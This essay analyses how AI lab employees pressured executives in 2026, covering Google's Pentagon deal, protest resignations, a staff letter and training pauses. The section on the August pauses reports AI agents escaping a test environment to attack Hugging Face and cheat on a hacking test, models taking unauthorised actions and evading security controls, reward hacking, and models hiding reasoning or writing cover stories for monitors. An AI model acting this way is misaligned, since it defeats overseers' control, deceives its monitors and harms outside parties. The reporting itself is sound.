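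Turner infers from these terms that Dean never threatened to leave. That is possible, but Pichai might also have received such a threat and signed anyway. There is no evidence that anyone Google could not easily replace threatened to leave unless it refused the deal. So the letters were not enough to stop the deal, but it is still unknown whether Turner's plan would have worked.

### The resignations that followed

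Turner left without another job. In June René Mayrhofer, a Google director responsible for Android security, announced that he was leaving too. He told colleagues that the decision had become "unavoidable" after Google let the Pentagon use its models for classified work, according to TechRadar. When Turner published his essay, he knew of nobody else who had left over the deal.

In October the BBC reported that two more DeepMind researchers, Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, had resigned. Liguori, a research engineer in London, said Google's growing military work made her "feel ashamed to work at Google", according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns*. Kirsch questioned whether Google could adequately monitor what the US military did with its technology, especially on classified networks. The BBC also found that other staff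 had left or were preparing to leave, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

Liguori had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through electricity grids. She objected to both the Pentagon deal and Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel. She stopped work the day after news of the Pentagon deal broke in April, using sick leave and holiday (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). In her farewell letter, she urged colleagues to "stay human" and wrote that she no longer thought their technology would do more good than harm.

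Google replied that it reviews public-sector contracts against its acceptable use policies and AI principles. A spokesperson added that employees have dedicated channels to raise concerns and that the company prohibits retaliation (quoted in Paul, 2026, *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts*). The assurance about contract reviews could not satisfy the people who had resigned, because the principles no longer excluded the work they objected to.

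These resignations probably gave Google little reason to cancel the deal. In 2018 staff resigned while Google was still deciding whether to renew Maven, so executives could hope to prevent further departures by giving up the contract. In 2026 the protest resignations came after Google had signed and were spread over about six months. Mayrhofer worked on phone software and Liguori on electricity, so their absence was unlikely to delay Gemini. Liguori concluded that petitions had not been enough and that staff should have gone on strike, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*.

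Google did give way on a clause that barred some British staff from ever criticising the company, which Liguori and Kirsch had publicised. On 30 October, nine days after Liguori's BBC interview, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag*. The resignations helped to win this concession, which required very little of Google, but the Pentagon deal stayed in place.

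### What changed between 2018 and 2026

| Possible explanation | In 2018 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the contract | About $9 million at first, with hopes of far more | Not public |
| Government pressure | No known threat to punish Google for refusing | A deadline for all AI contractors, and a penalty for Anthropic |
| Conduct of rivals | Microsoft and Amazon had military contracts | Seven other companies had agreements for classified networks |
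| Labour market | Strong demand for software engineers | Layoffs, but intense competition for top AI researchers |
| Tolerance of protest | Staff could organise on internal mailing lists | Google had closed many of the lists and fired protesters |

Money is the explanation with the least evidence. Nobody outside the deal knows what it is worth to Google, and in 2018 the company gave up its bid for a much bigger contract than Maven. On 11 February 2026 it also withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, after the Pentagon had selected its proposal to advance. Google officially blamed a lack of resources, but Bloomberg saw records showing that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review. Still, a modest contract can matter to a company that sells the government many other things.

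Government pressure is a much better explanation. By the time Google signed, the Pentagon had set a deadline and punished the one lab that openly refused. Turner had warned managers that Google would give in, because it had many government contracts to protect and faced government antitrust cases. Refusing in 2026 could have put much of Google's other business at risk, whereas in 2018 it meant losing a contract. In the model, C had risen far above the value of the deal itself.

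Google dropped its rule on weapons two weeks after President Trump returned to office and 11 months before the Pentagon's memo, so this pressure cannot explain the decision. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, speculated that the company feared ill-treatment if it refused to make weapons, but said he had no inside information. Hassabis publicly gave a geopolitical reason. His concern about the security of democracies may have been sincere, and it would have made executives less willing to refuse military work even without a threat from Washington.

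OpenAI's case also shows that the Pentagon's demands left some room for concessions. OpenAI faced the same demands as Google, yet promised to renegotiate after criticism from staff and customers. Google's contract attracted less attention than OpenAI's, even though experts considered its protections weaker. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many of his colleagues did not know about Google's deal. He thought the company hoped people had moved on after the anger at OpenAI. Better-informed staff and customers might have won a change in the wording, even if they could not have stopped the deal.

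Rivals were already working with the military in 2018, so their presence alone cannot explain Google's change. But by 2026 a refusal from Google would have made little difference to the Pentagon. On 1 May that year the Pentagon named eight companies, including Google and OpenAI, with agreements covering classified networks. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, said the department would "never again" rely on a single AI provider. If the Pentagon can replace any one lab, that lab's staff can keep their employer out of military work but can do little to stop other companies from doing it.

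The agreements also left staff with fewer employers to move to. A DeepMind researcher who disliked Google's terms would have found "lawful use" terms at OpenAI and xAI too. Anthropic had refused such terms and was hiring, so it was an obvious alternative. Its refusal made a threat to leave Google more believable for some employees, but the penalty it suffered gave Google's executives a stronger reason not to refuse as well.

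Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, thought cost-cutting and layoffs had weakened tech workers generally. She said companies wanted to spend the money on AI, which they thought might even replace engineers. She may well be right about most of Google's workforce, but not about the most sought-after researchers, as Noam Shazeer's and John Jumper's moves to rival labs showed in June. Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion to bring in Shazeer and part of his start-up's team, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). A few people therefore had more leverage than anyone did in 2018, but as far as is known, none of them used it against the Pentagon deal.

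Google had also made it harder for staff to organise. Laura Nolan said that after Maven the company shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. In 2024 it fired dozens of staff who had protested against Project Nimbus. Turner worked around these limits by posting about the Pentagon in a DeepMind discussion channel, noting who reacted with a heart, and privately asking those people to sign his petition. More than 125 people reacted. This method was slow and could not reach people outside the channel.

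One DeepMind researcher said around 1,000 people had signed the 2026 letter, a quarter as many as signed the 2018 Maven petition, although Google's workforce had roughly doubled in the meantime. Some of the drop may reflect a change of opinion, since newer employees joined a company that already sold AI to governments. Fear probably mattered too, because current and former employees told the BBC that speaking out about military work could harm their careers.

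Secrecy also helped management. Google never announced the deal to its staff, and described it to Business Insider as an amendment to an existing contract. The Maven contract had an expiry date, so employees could campaign against its renewal. In 2026 most employees had little chance to make any threat before Google had committed itself.

Government pressure is the best-supported reason why Google accepted the Pentagon's terms, while secrecy and restrictions on organising better explain why staff resistance was weaker. It is unclear whether a protest on the scale of 2018 would have changed the outcome, because four thousand signatures might have been enough to make Google give up a small contract but not to make it risk the treatment Anthropic received from the government.

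### Making a promise harder to withdraw

Turner designed his 25-page proposal to keep working after the executives' initial goodwill faded. Under it, Google would not let its AI select and attack people without appropriate human control, or use bulk data to profile people who were not already under investigation. Dean, as chief scientist, would appoint seven senior staff to review military contracts. Their advice would not bind Pichai, but if he overruled them, Google would have to disclose it in a yearly report to all its AI employees. Google would also have to reveal any breaches it had found and give notice before dissolving the group.

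These disclosures would raise the model's B, because executives could no longer abandon the limits quietly. They would also give staff something definite to organise around before Google signed a contract. But the proposal depended heavily on the chief scientist, who could side with management and appoint a review body that never objected.

Hassabis doubts that such structures work at all. Recalling his failed attempt to give DeepMind more independence, he told a biographer that even a governance board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch". He had decided that he could do more by earning the trust of Google's leaders and taking part in their decisions. Turner answered that someone in that position faces the same pressure as a board, along with loyalty to colleagues and a large financial stake in the company. The 2026 contract favours Turner's argument, since it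 contained no binding limit on weapons or surveillance. However, Hassabis may have prevented something worse that outsiders never heard about.

The drone contest shows that an internal review could still stop a project in 2026, even without the old rule. Ethics reviewers can reject a drone swarm because they know what it is for. An "any lawful purpose" contract avoids this kind of review because Google does not know which classified tasks the Pentagon will give Gemini.

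Some of DeepMind's British staff have tried to gain a more permanent say through a union. In May 2026 they asked Google to restore its pledge on weapons and surveillance, set up an independent ethics body, and give individuals the right to refuse work on moral grounds. Fortune (2026) reported that their campaign included plans for "research strikes", in which staff would stop work on products such as Gemini. A right to refuse would be useful even if Google never restored the pledge, because each person could use it without persuading thousands of colleagues to sign a letter.

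Talks on voluntary recognition failed. On 12 November the Communication Workers Union and Unite asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body that handles union recognition disputes, to allow a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). A union official accused management of treating the issue as a box-ticking exercise. Google said it had listened to staff on both sides and acted in good faith.

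*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that by 1 December organisers expected a vote soon among about 1,200 people in London. A majority of votes would oblige Google to negotiate with the unions, and Google could not end that obligation simply by editing a web page. But under British law, a union that wins recognition through such a vote can compel an employer to bargain over only pay, hours and holidays, so the unions could discuss military work with Google only if Google agreed.

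## Protest resignations, the staff letter and the training pauses of 2026

The DeepMind researchers who resigned over Google's Pentagon deal gave up their leverage by leaving, as anyone who resigns in protest does. A resignation can still matter if it changes how other people behave.

Suppose one researcher's exit raises the chance that each of 100 colleagues will leave from 2% to 5%. The lab should then expect five of them to leave instead of two. At $50 million each, the figure used earlier, the three extra departures add $150 million to the expected loss, three times the cost of losing the first researcher. If the exit doesn't make colleagues more likely to leave, there is no such added loss. Recruits can also add to the loss by turning down offers, and reporters and lawmakers can make a decision more expensive in ways unrelated to staffing.

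Economists would call a protest resignation a costly signal. People outside a lab cannot easily check a researcher's warning, but they can see what the researcher gave up, and someone who forfeits valuable shares probably believes their own warning. The warning may still be wrong, and executives who want to respond need to know what the researcher wanted them to change.

### Exits that left the decision in place

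In May 2024 OpenAI lost both leaders of its Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems far more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever left without publicly criticizing the company. Jan Leike wrote on X that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its members into other groups. Leike joined Anthropic later that month.

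Eleven days after Leike's posts, OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee, which can now halt the release of a model. His criticism may have sped this up, although OpenAI was starting to train its next large model and had its own reasons to show that somebody was supervising the work. But Leike had wanted OpenAI to put far more of its effort into preparing for more powerful systems, and the company broke up the team he had led for that purpose.

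Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, announced in The New York Times in February 2026 that she was resigning over a single product decision, the introduction of advertising in ChatGPT. According to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, she compared OpenAI with Facebook and wrote that users had entrusted the chatbot with an unprecedented "archive of human candor". OpenAI had promised to label the ads and keep them from influencing ChatGPT's answers. Hitzig expected the company to weaken that promise because advertising would give it "strong incentives to override its own rules". Google had already weakened its promise on weapons.

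OpenAI continued with the advertising. Withdrawing it would have given up a new source of revenue without bringing Hitzig back. Her article could have given OpenAI more reason to withdraw it if many users or colleagues had left in response, but there is no sign that they did.

Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned in the same week with a two-page letter warning that "the world is in peril". He wrote about several connected crises, including AI, and about constant pressure to set aside what mattered most, and he planned to study poetry. As Tech Brew describes the letter, he did not object to a particular decision, so Anthropic's executives could not have kept him by reversing one. The letter could still unsettle his colleagues, but it gave them no specific change to demand.

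Two xAI co-founders, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, also left that week, but neither exit was a protest resignation by the definition used here. Both men posted friendly farewells, and Elon Musk suggested that he had pushed them out. Reporters still tended to treat the week's exits as one event. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) linked Sharma and Hitzig as part of a wider warning from people inside the industry, and Tech Brew counted Wu and Ba among those "loud quitting".

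### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

The resignation that attracted the most attention came seven months later, when Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X on the evening of 8 September 2026 that he had left Anthropic. Coxon was 27 and much less senior than Leike. He had worked on pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, when the model learns from an enormous body of text and other data.

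Coxon had spent three years doing this research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He accused both of racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) that could improve itself, and warned that such systems would be able to hack anything and acquire real power and resources. He said the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and denied that this was marketing. He also said that executives and senior researchers chose moderate words for the press but were more frightened in private.

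Coxon criticised many people at OpenAI for not grasping how much was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff did grasp it, but felt obliged to beat their rivals, whom they expected to be less careful. Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* reports that he called this a "hubristic gamble" that people should not decide on in a company's internal chat. He argued that anyone who wanted to rush AI safety work should first be much more certain that no safer route existed.

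His proposals were mostly about the whole industry. He thought that the Hugging Face attack had made it easier for American labs to agree on a slower pace, and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. He also asked researchers directly whether they were prepared to start advanced training runs without understanding the resulting systems.

Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He worried about what would happen as the pressure grew, since people in a race "have to cut corners". His resignation gave the public an insider's judgement about incentives and a report of what his colleagues believed, but not the kind of evidence a regulator could use to punish the company.

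He left Anthropic after only four months, shortly before the company was due to list on the stock market. He told Axios that staff needed six months before any of their shares vested, so he left with none, and he pointed out that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. This made it hard to dismiss his warning as promotion. But his short stay limited how much he could have seen there, although he could compare Anthropic with OpenAI from experience.

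*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Coxon's thread drew 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation, which implies about six million for Leike. Coxon also gave interviews to The Wall Street Journal and Axios. Seniority cannot explain the difference, because Leike had run a team and Coxon had not. The timing probably helped Coxon, who posted weeks after AI agents had attacked a real company and just before one of the largest stock market listings in history.

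### Colleagues, lawmakers and the chief executive respond

Two senior researchers at Anthropic backed Coxon within a day and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger leads the company's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He wrote that Coxon was correct, that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, and that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said in a personal capacity that employees in more senior roles were more worried. He attributed the continued development of AI to commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

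Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, considered these endorsements the main difference from earlier resignations. Without them, Anthropic could have treated Coxon as a recent recruit who had misjudged the company. But Hubinger's estimate was closer to expert opinion than the reaction suggested. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly severe from losing control of advanced AI. The public learned more about who at Anthropic was willing to say such things under their own name than about the size of the risk.

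Neither Hubinger nor Marks threatened to leave. Like the OpenAI employees' political gifts, their posts left executives to guess whether they ever would.

Lawmakers also responded to the resignation. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, reports that Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. Representative Lori Trahan said Congress should "get off the sidelines". The resignation gave them an occasion to argue for measures they probably already supported, since Trahan had recently introduced her own bill on advanced AI and Sanders is unlikely to have decided on his within a day.

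Coxon's posts may also have affected what Anthropic told investors. Azeem Azhar, an investor and researcher, argued that if the company was honest, it would list the danger in its S-1, its IPO filing. The filing of 26 October devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks and mentioned "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Omitting these risks would have been awkward after Hubinger's post, but Anthropic had talked about them for years, as The State of AI notes, so its lawyers might well have included them without Coxon.

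Dario Amodei said of the warning, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." On 12 September, four days after the resignation, he published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. He added that this did not mean halting training or technical progress, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026).

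The dates suggest that Amodei was answering Coxon, but he had held much of this position for months. In June he argued that AI risks had become "undeniable" and called for binding regulation. That month Anthropic published a paper by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, arguing that without global coordination companies would have to make safety decisions under competitive pressure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. The resignation may have led Amodei to publish the essay sooner or sharpen its wording, but it probably did not change his mind. It also did not lead to the temporary ban that Coxon thought might be necessary. Anthropic released its next model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after the essay.

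### "Pacing the Frontier" and the events around it

Coxon resigned during a series of incidents, protests and pauses, and their order rules out some claims about what caused what.

| Date in 2026 | What staff did | What happened at the labs |
|---|---|---|
| July | | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face during a test |
| 28 July | "Pacing the Frontier" letter becomes public | OpenAI and Anthropic endorse it within hours |
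| Late July | | Reports emerge of unauthorised actions by Anthropic's models |
| By 10 August | | OpenAI pauses part of its work on Astra |
| 18 August | | OpenAI says it paused some training for two weeks |
| Around 31 August | | Anthropic says it paused some training for several weeks |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns; Hubinger and Marks then back him | |
| 12 September | | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier* |
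| Late September | | OpenAI delays training again and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 26 October | | Anthropic discloses that it has delayed its next pretraining run |
| 24 November | Axios reports staff fears about unreleased models | |
| 30 November | | Amodei explains the delay |

Both of the August pauses came before Coxon left, so his resignation cannot have caused them. The letter could have.

Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies signed a letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow the development of the most advanced AI if necessary. Washenko (2026), in *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*, reported that the letter had about 1,000 signatures on the day it appeared. By 9 September, Nolan put the number above 1,300.

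The letter is an odd case of staff pressure because several of the people in charge signed it. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei and two other Anthropic co-founders, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, as signatories, along with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They were joining their staff in a request to the government. Anthropic's leaders had been asking for coordination since June, so in their case the letter fails a basic test of influence because they had no contrary plan for it to change.

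Endorsing it also required little of either company, because the mechanism did not yet exist and, if run by the government, would slow competitors too. Executives who disliked the idea could have found it easier to agree than to oppose 1,000 employees in public. The speed of the endorsements suggests that both companies knew about the letter beforehand and that any argument about it had taken place in private.

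### Why the labs paused in August

Some people in the industry credited the letter with the August pauses. Roon, a popular commentator on X who is widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, asked, "Pacing the frontier success story?" He added that next time the labs should act "before there's any absurd loss of control events", so even his account placed such events before the pauses.

A good deal of evidence suggests that the incidents were the main cause. OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face to cheat on an internal hacking test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic found that the model had kept believing it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was connected to the live internet.

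Both companies traced part of the problem to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards and may discover that cheating also earns them. Each company paused some training and then introduced safeguards against the kind of failure it had seen. OpenAI installed monitoring that alerts its safety and security teams within 30 minutes and automatically pauses the model if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test, and cut most of the outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters. Anthropic had been moving about 150 product engineers onto security work since April, before the letter and the summer's incidents.

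The companies repaired their test environments. If they had mainly been trying to satisfy the signatories, they would probably have announced something closer to the letter's request, such as an agreement with each other about pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

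The letter alone does not explain why OpenAI and Anthropic paused and other labs apparently did not. Employees of Google DeepMind and Meta signed it too, yet when Anthropic announced its pause, Nolan described it as only the second leading lab to reveal one. OpenAI and Anthropic, unlike the others, had just disclosed serious incidents. However, Google or Meta may have paused something without saying so, and their signatories may have been fewer or less important.

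Another reason OpenAI slowed work on Astra was that, after testing, it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public example of a leading lab slowing a model over cyber risk. Anthropic was less willing to accept a general pause. On 14 August, more than two weeks after endorsing the letter, it said its most capable models would not need to be paused if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

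This evidence suggests that executives would probably have paused training without the letter, though it doesn't prove that the letter had no effect. Hypothetically, if executives paused training after such incidents 80% of the time without a letter and 90% of the time with one, the chance that a letter made the difference in a pause that followed it would be 10 in 90, or about 11%.

The letter could also have affected how long the pauses lasted or how openly the companies described them, but there is less evidence for this. OpenAI paused only briefly. On 28 August it began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, as it told reporters on the day Coxon resigned.

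### Investors and governments

Both companies were preparing to go public. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described them as trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were not unacceptably dangerous. A second break-in shortly before a listing could have been disastrous, so executives had a strong financial reason to fix their security even if no employee had complained.

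But the listings also gave the companies a reason to keep training. Investors were buying shares in companies that released better models every few months, and customers could move to a competitor that did not stop. The planned sales therefore better explain a short, well-publicised pause than a long delay. They also made staff pressure more dangerous to the companies, since investors would learn of a resignation like Coxon's just as they were deciding what to pay.

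Governments had influence even though, as far as is known, they had not ordered anyone to stop. The UK institute was running the test in which Mythos 5 misbehaved, so Anthropic could hardly have kept the incident secret. After Coxon's resignation, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company wanted "a lawful, verifiable way" for the industry to pace its releases together, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. A company that hopes to shape such a system has reason to look responsible before lawmakers design it.

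### The shelved model and the delayed training run

OpenAI paused again in September, delaying training of its most powerful models after one of them got around security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Later that month Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits.

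This followed the letter and Coxon's resignation, but the test results would be enough to explain it. A company that releases a model it knows exceeds its instructions risks a repeat of the Hugging Face incident among its customers. Employees presumably ran those tests, so some may have influenced the decision through their expertise.

Anthropic's delay is harder to explain because no incident came just before it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei writing on 30 November that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy the model. Amodei said the company had acted "proactively" and not in response to an incident or a credible suspicion of one.

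Six days earlier, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) had described internal arguments at both labs. More than two dozen people told Mills that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models. Some wanted to keep new models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training them. Her sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Employees feared that executives would put profit before safety, and several thought their leaders no longer grasped how serious the risks were.

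Anthropic's executives had decided to delay pretraining at least four weeks before Mills's article, so the article did not force the decision. The company had disclosed the delay in its S-1 on 26 October, and its spokesperson mentioned it in the article. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter, Anthropic stated in the filing that it had "recently" chosen to delay a new model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft.

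The arguments she described could still have influenced it, because they may have been going on for months before anyone told a reporter. This makes quiet pressure from staff more plausible here than in August, when the incidents gave executives an overwhelming reason to act. But there is no public account of a researcher asking for this delay, or of an executive agreeing to one to keep staff.

Anthropic also had a record of holding models back. In October Amodei wrote that the company had withheld Mythos from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. That was before the letter and before Coxon joined the public argument. If executives were already willing to accept such losses, staff pressure is less needed to explain the November delay.

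Keeping a few researchers would not have justified the delay on financial grounds alone. If a delay costs a tenth of revenue while it lasts, as roughly assumed earlier, six weeks would cost Anthropic about $770 million, more than the $600 million it would lose in the earlier example if all twelve researchers quit. The real cost may be lower or come later, since Anthropic released new versions of two models on 9 November and only the next generation is delayed.

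Tech Trenches points out that outsiders cannot check the delay, because they never saw the original start date and will not see the day training begins. The newsletter still believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It also notes that the company first presented the delay to investors as a business risk, then to everyone as leadership on safety eleven days after its shares began trading. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of the essay, though index funds had to buy them that day regardless.

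Other commitments in the essay come closer to what the July letter and Coxon had wanted. After training any model that advances the state of the art, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require all leading labs to wait 60 to 90 days. On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. thezvi had concluded from the S-1 that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, except by letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The six-week delay and the 14-day wait are small exceptions to that conclusion, and the company can end both when it chooses.

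### Did executives fear losing people?

OpenAI and Anthropic cited incidents, test results and security as reasons for their pauses. Neither mentioned the risk of staff leaving, though executives who worried about setting a precedent would have avoided mentioning the risk.

Anthropic's S-1 lists failure to keep key staff as a risk, but almost every technology company gives investors a similar warning. A critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, argues that Anthropic is under strong pressure to appear faithful to its values because it wants to keep talented and loyal employees. The post leaves open what the company would do "when it matters most". This is an outsider's reading of the incentives, and appearing faithful to a value can be much easier than acting on it.

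The closest thing to a first-hand statement comes from Amodei, and it is about job candidates. In his November essay, he wrote that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic had recruited chose it because of some responsible practice. He asks those who accept to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He claimed that once a few candidates have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

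Amodei was defending Anthropic's strategy of influencing its rivals by example, so he had a reason to exaggerate. He named no company or practice in the passage. But a lab that responds this way to losing recruits would presumably also respond to losing employees for the same reason, and many candidates could learn from one public resignation which practices to ask about. Coxon himself had joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety.

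thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked the idea but doubted what the candidates' explanations reveal. Someone who wants a job at Anthropic has to fit its culture, and may praise its safety practices partly to do so. Rival executives would then overestimate how many researchers care about those practices, and might adopt them to prevent losses that they were never going to suffer.

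## How companies restrain and punish dissent

Job candidates can tell a lab why they turned it down, because they have signed nothing and have no job there to lose. Employees and former employees are often less free to speak. Executives can use contracts and discipline to weaken a threat to leave without conceding anything. Making it more expensive to leave reduces the chance that each objector will go (q in the earlier model). Keeping leavers quiet reduces the harm each departure does (v), because colleagues and recruits never hear what was wrong. Making it risky to object reduces the number of people who join the threat (n).

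### OpenAI's exit agreements

Unvested shares discourage staff at any lab from leaving. Until May 2024, OpenAI also threatened to take back shares that departing staff had already earned. It asked them to sign an agreement that barred them from ever criticising the company (a non-disparagement clause) and from telling anyone that the agreement existed.

Vox disclosed OpenAI's exit terms on 17 May 2024. The paperwork gave departing employees 60 days to sign or lose their vested equity. It also allowed OpenAI to bar former employees from the share sales it arranged, which were practically the only way to turn the equity into cash. Even people who kept their shares might therefore never have been paid for them.

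Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly, refused to sign. His refusal put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), an opinion article that argues for stronger legal protection.

Such terms can save a company far more than they cost. In the earlier example, a clause that kept the departing researcher silent, and so kept three colleagues from following, would save the lab $150 million. The lab could pay $2 million for that silence and still come out ahead, but OpenAI sought silence from departing employees by threatening to withhold money they thought was already theirs.

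The agreements also made departures harder to interpret. Outsiders could not tell whether former employees stayed silent because they were content or because they had signed. But Kokotajlo's refusal to sign was costly, which made his warning more credible.

The day after Vox's report, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the provision allowing it to do so should not have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published corporate documents that bore his signature and gave the company these powers over vested equity. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from the non-disparagement clause, unless the company had likewise promised not to disparage them. These changes allowed Kokotajlo to keep his shares and criticize the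 company.

In this case, departures changed only OpenAI's terms for departing staff. The documents prove that the earlier terms existed, and OpenAI reversed them within days of the disclosure. Bad publicity may have worried executives more than the prospect of losing staff, but the two are hard to separate, because every employee with vested shares had just learned that the company could threaten to cancel them. OpenAI also lost little by reversing the terms. If it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares, as Altman said, it gave up the ability to make that threat but no revenue.

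The change helped later objectors such as Zoë Hitzig, who criticized ChatGPT's advertising in The New York Times in 2026. The old terms would have put any vested shares she held at risk. Google did not give up enforcing its similar clause in Britain until October 2026.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published a letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements still stopped them from voicing concerns. They wanted an anonymous way to report risks to a company's board, regulators and independent experts, and freedom to go public if that failed. OpenAI answered that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), but a company-run hotline is of limited use to someone whose complaint is about the company's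 leaders.

Several senators also wrote to OpenAI that summer. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz, they pointed out that OpenAI required its suppliers to protect whistleblowers from retaliation, and asked whether OpenAI protected its own.

### Non-competes and paid leave

Companies can also restrict where people work next. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had put non-compete clauses in the contracts of some AI staff in Britain. Former employees said the clauses lasted six months for some people working on Gemini and as long as a year for some senior researchers. Some staff continued to draw a salary while they waited, which British employers call garden leave. Google said it used non-competes selectively, to protect its legitimate interests. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind employee then at Microsoft, wrote publicly that DeepMind staff contacted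 him every week "in despair" about how to escape their contracts.

Paid leave protects a researcher's income, but a year is a long absence in a field where labs replace their best models every few months, so the prospect makes people less willing to quit. The delay also limits the harm to the lab when they do quit, because much of what they know about its methods will be out of date by the time they join a competitor. The lab pays a year's salary, which may be far less than a rival would gain from hiring the person immediately.

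A non-compete does little to stop someone who plans to leave the industry or who, like Alex Turner, resigns without another job. It matters more to people who want to continue the same work elsewhere. A researcher in London who preferred Anthropic's position on military contracts might have had to wait up to a year to join the company, and Google's managers would have known that when judging how likely such people were to leave.

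Almost all non-competes are unenforceable in California, including, since 2024, those signed elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, so their researchers can move between them immediately, as Jan Leike did in 2024. He still had to keep OpenAI's secrets, because the ban doesn't affect duties of confidentiality.

Elsewhere in the United States, the rules on non-competes vary by state because a federal court blocked a nationwide ban in 2024. British courts will enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate interest and goes no further than necessary. A threat to join a rival may therefore carry less weight at DeepMind's London headquarters than at Google's offices in California.

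### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

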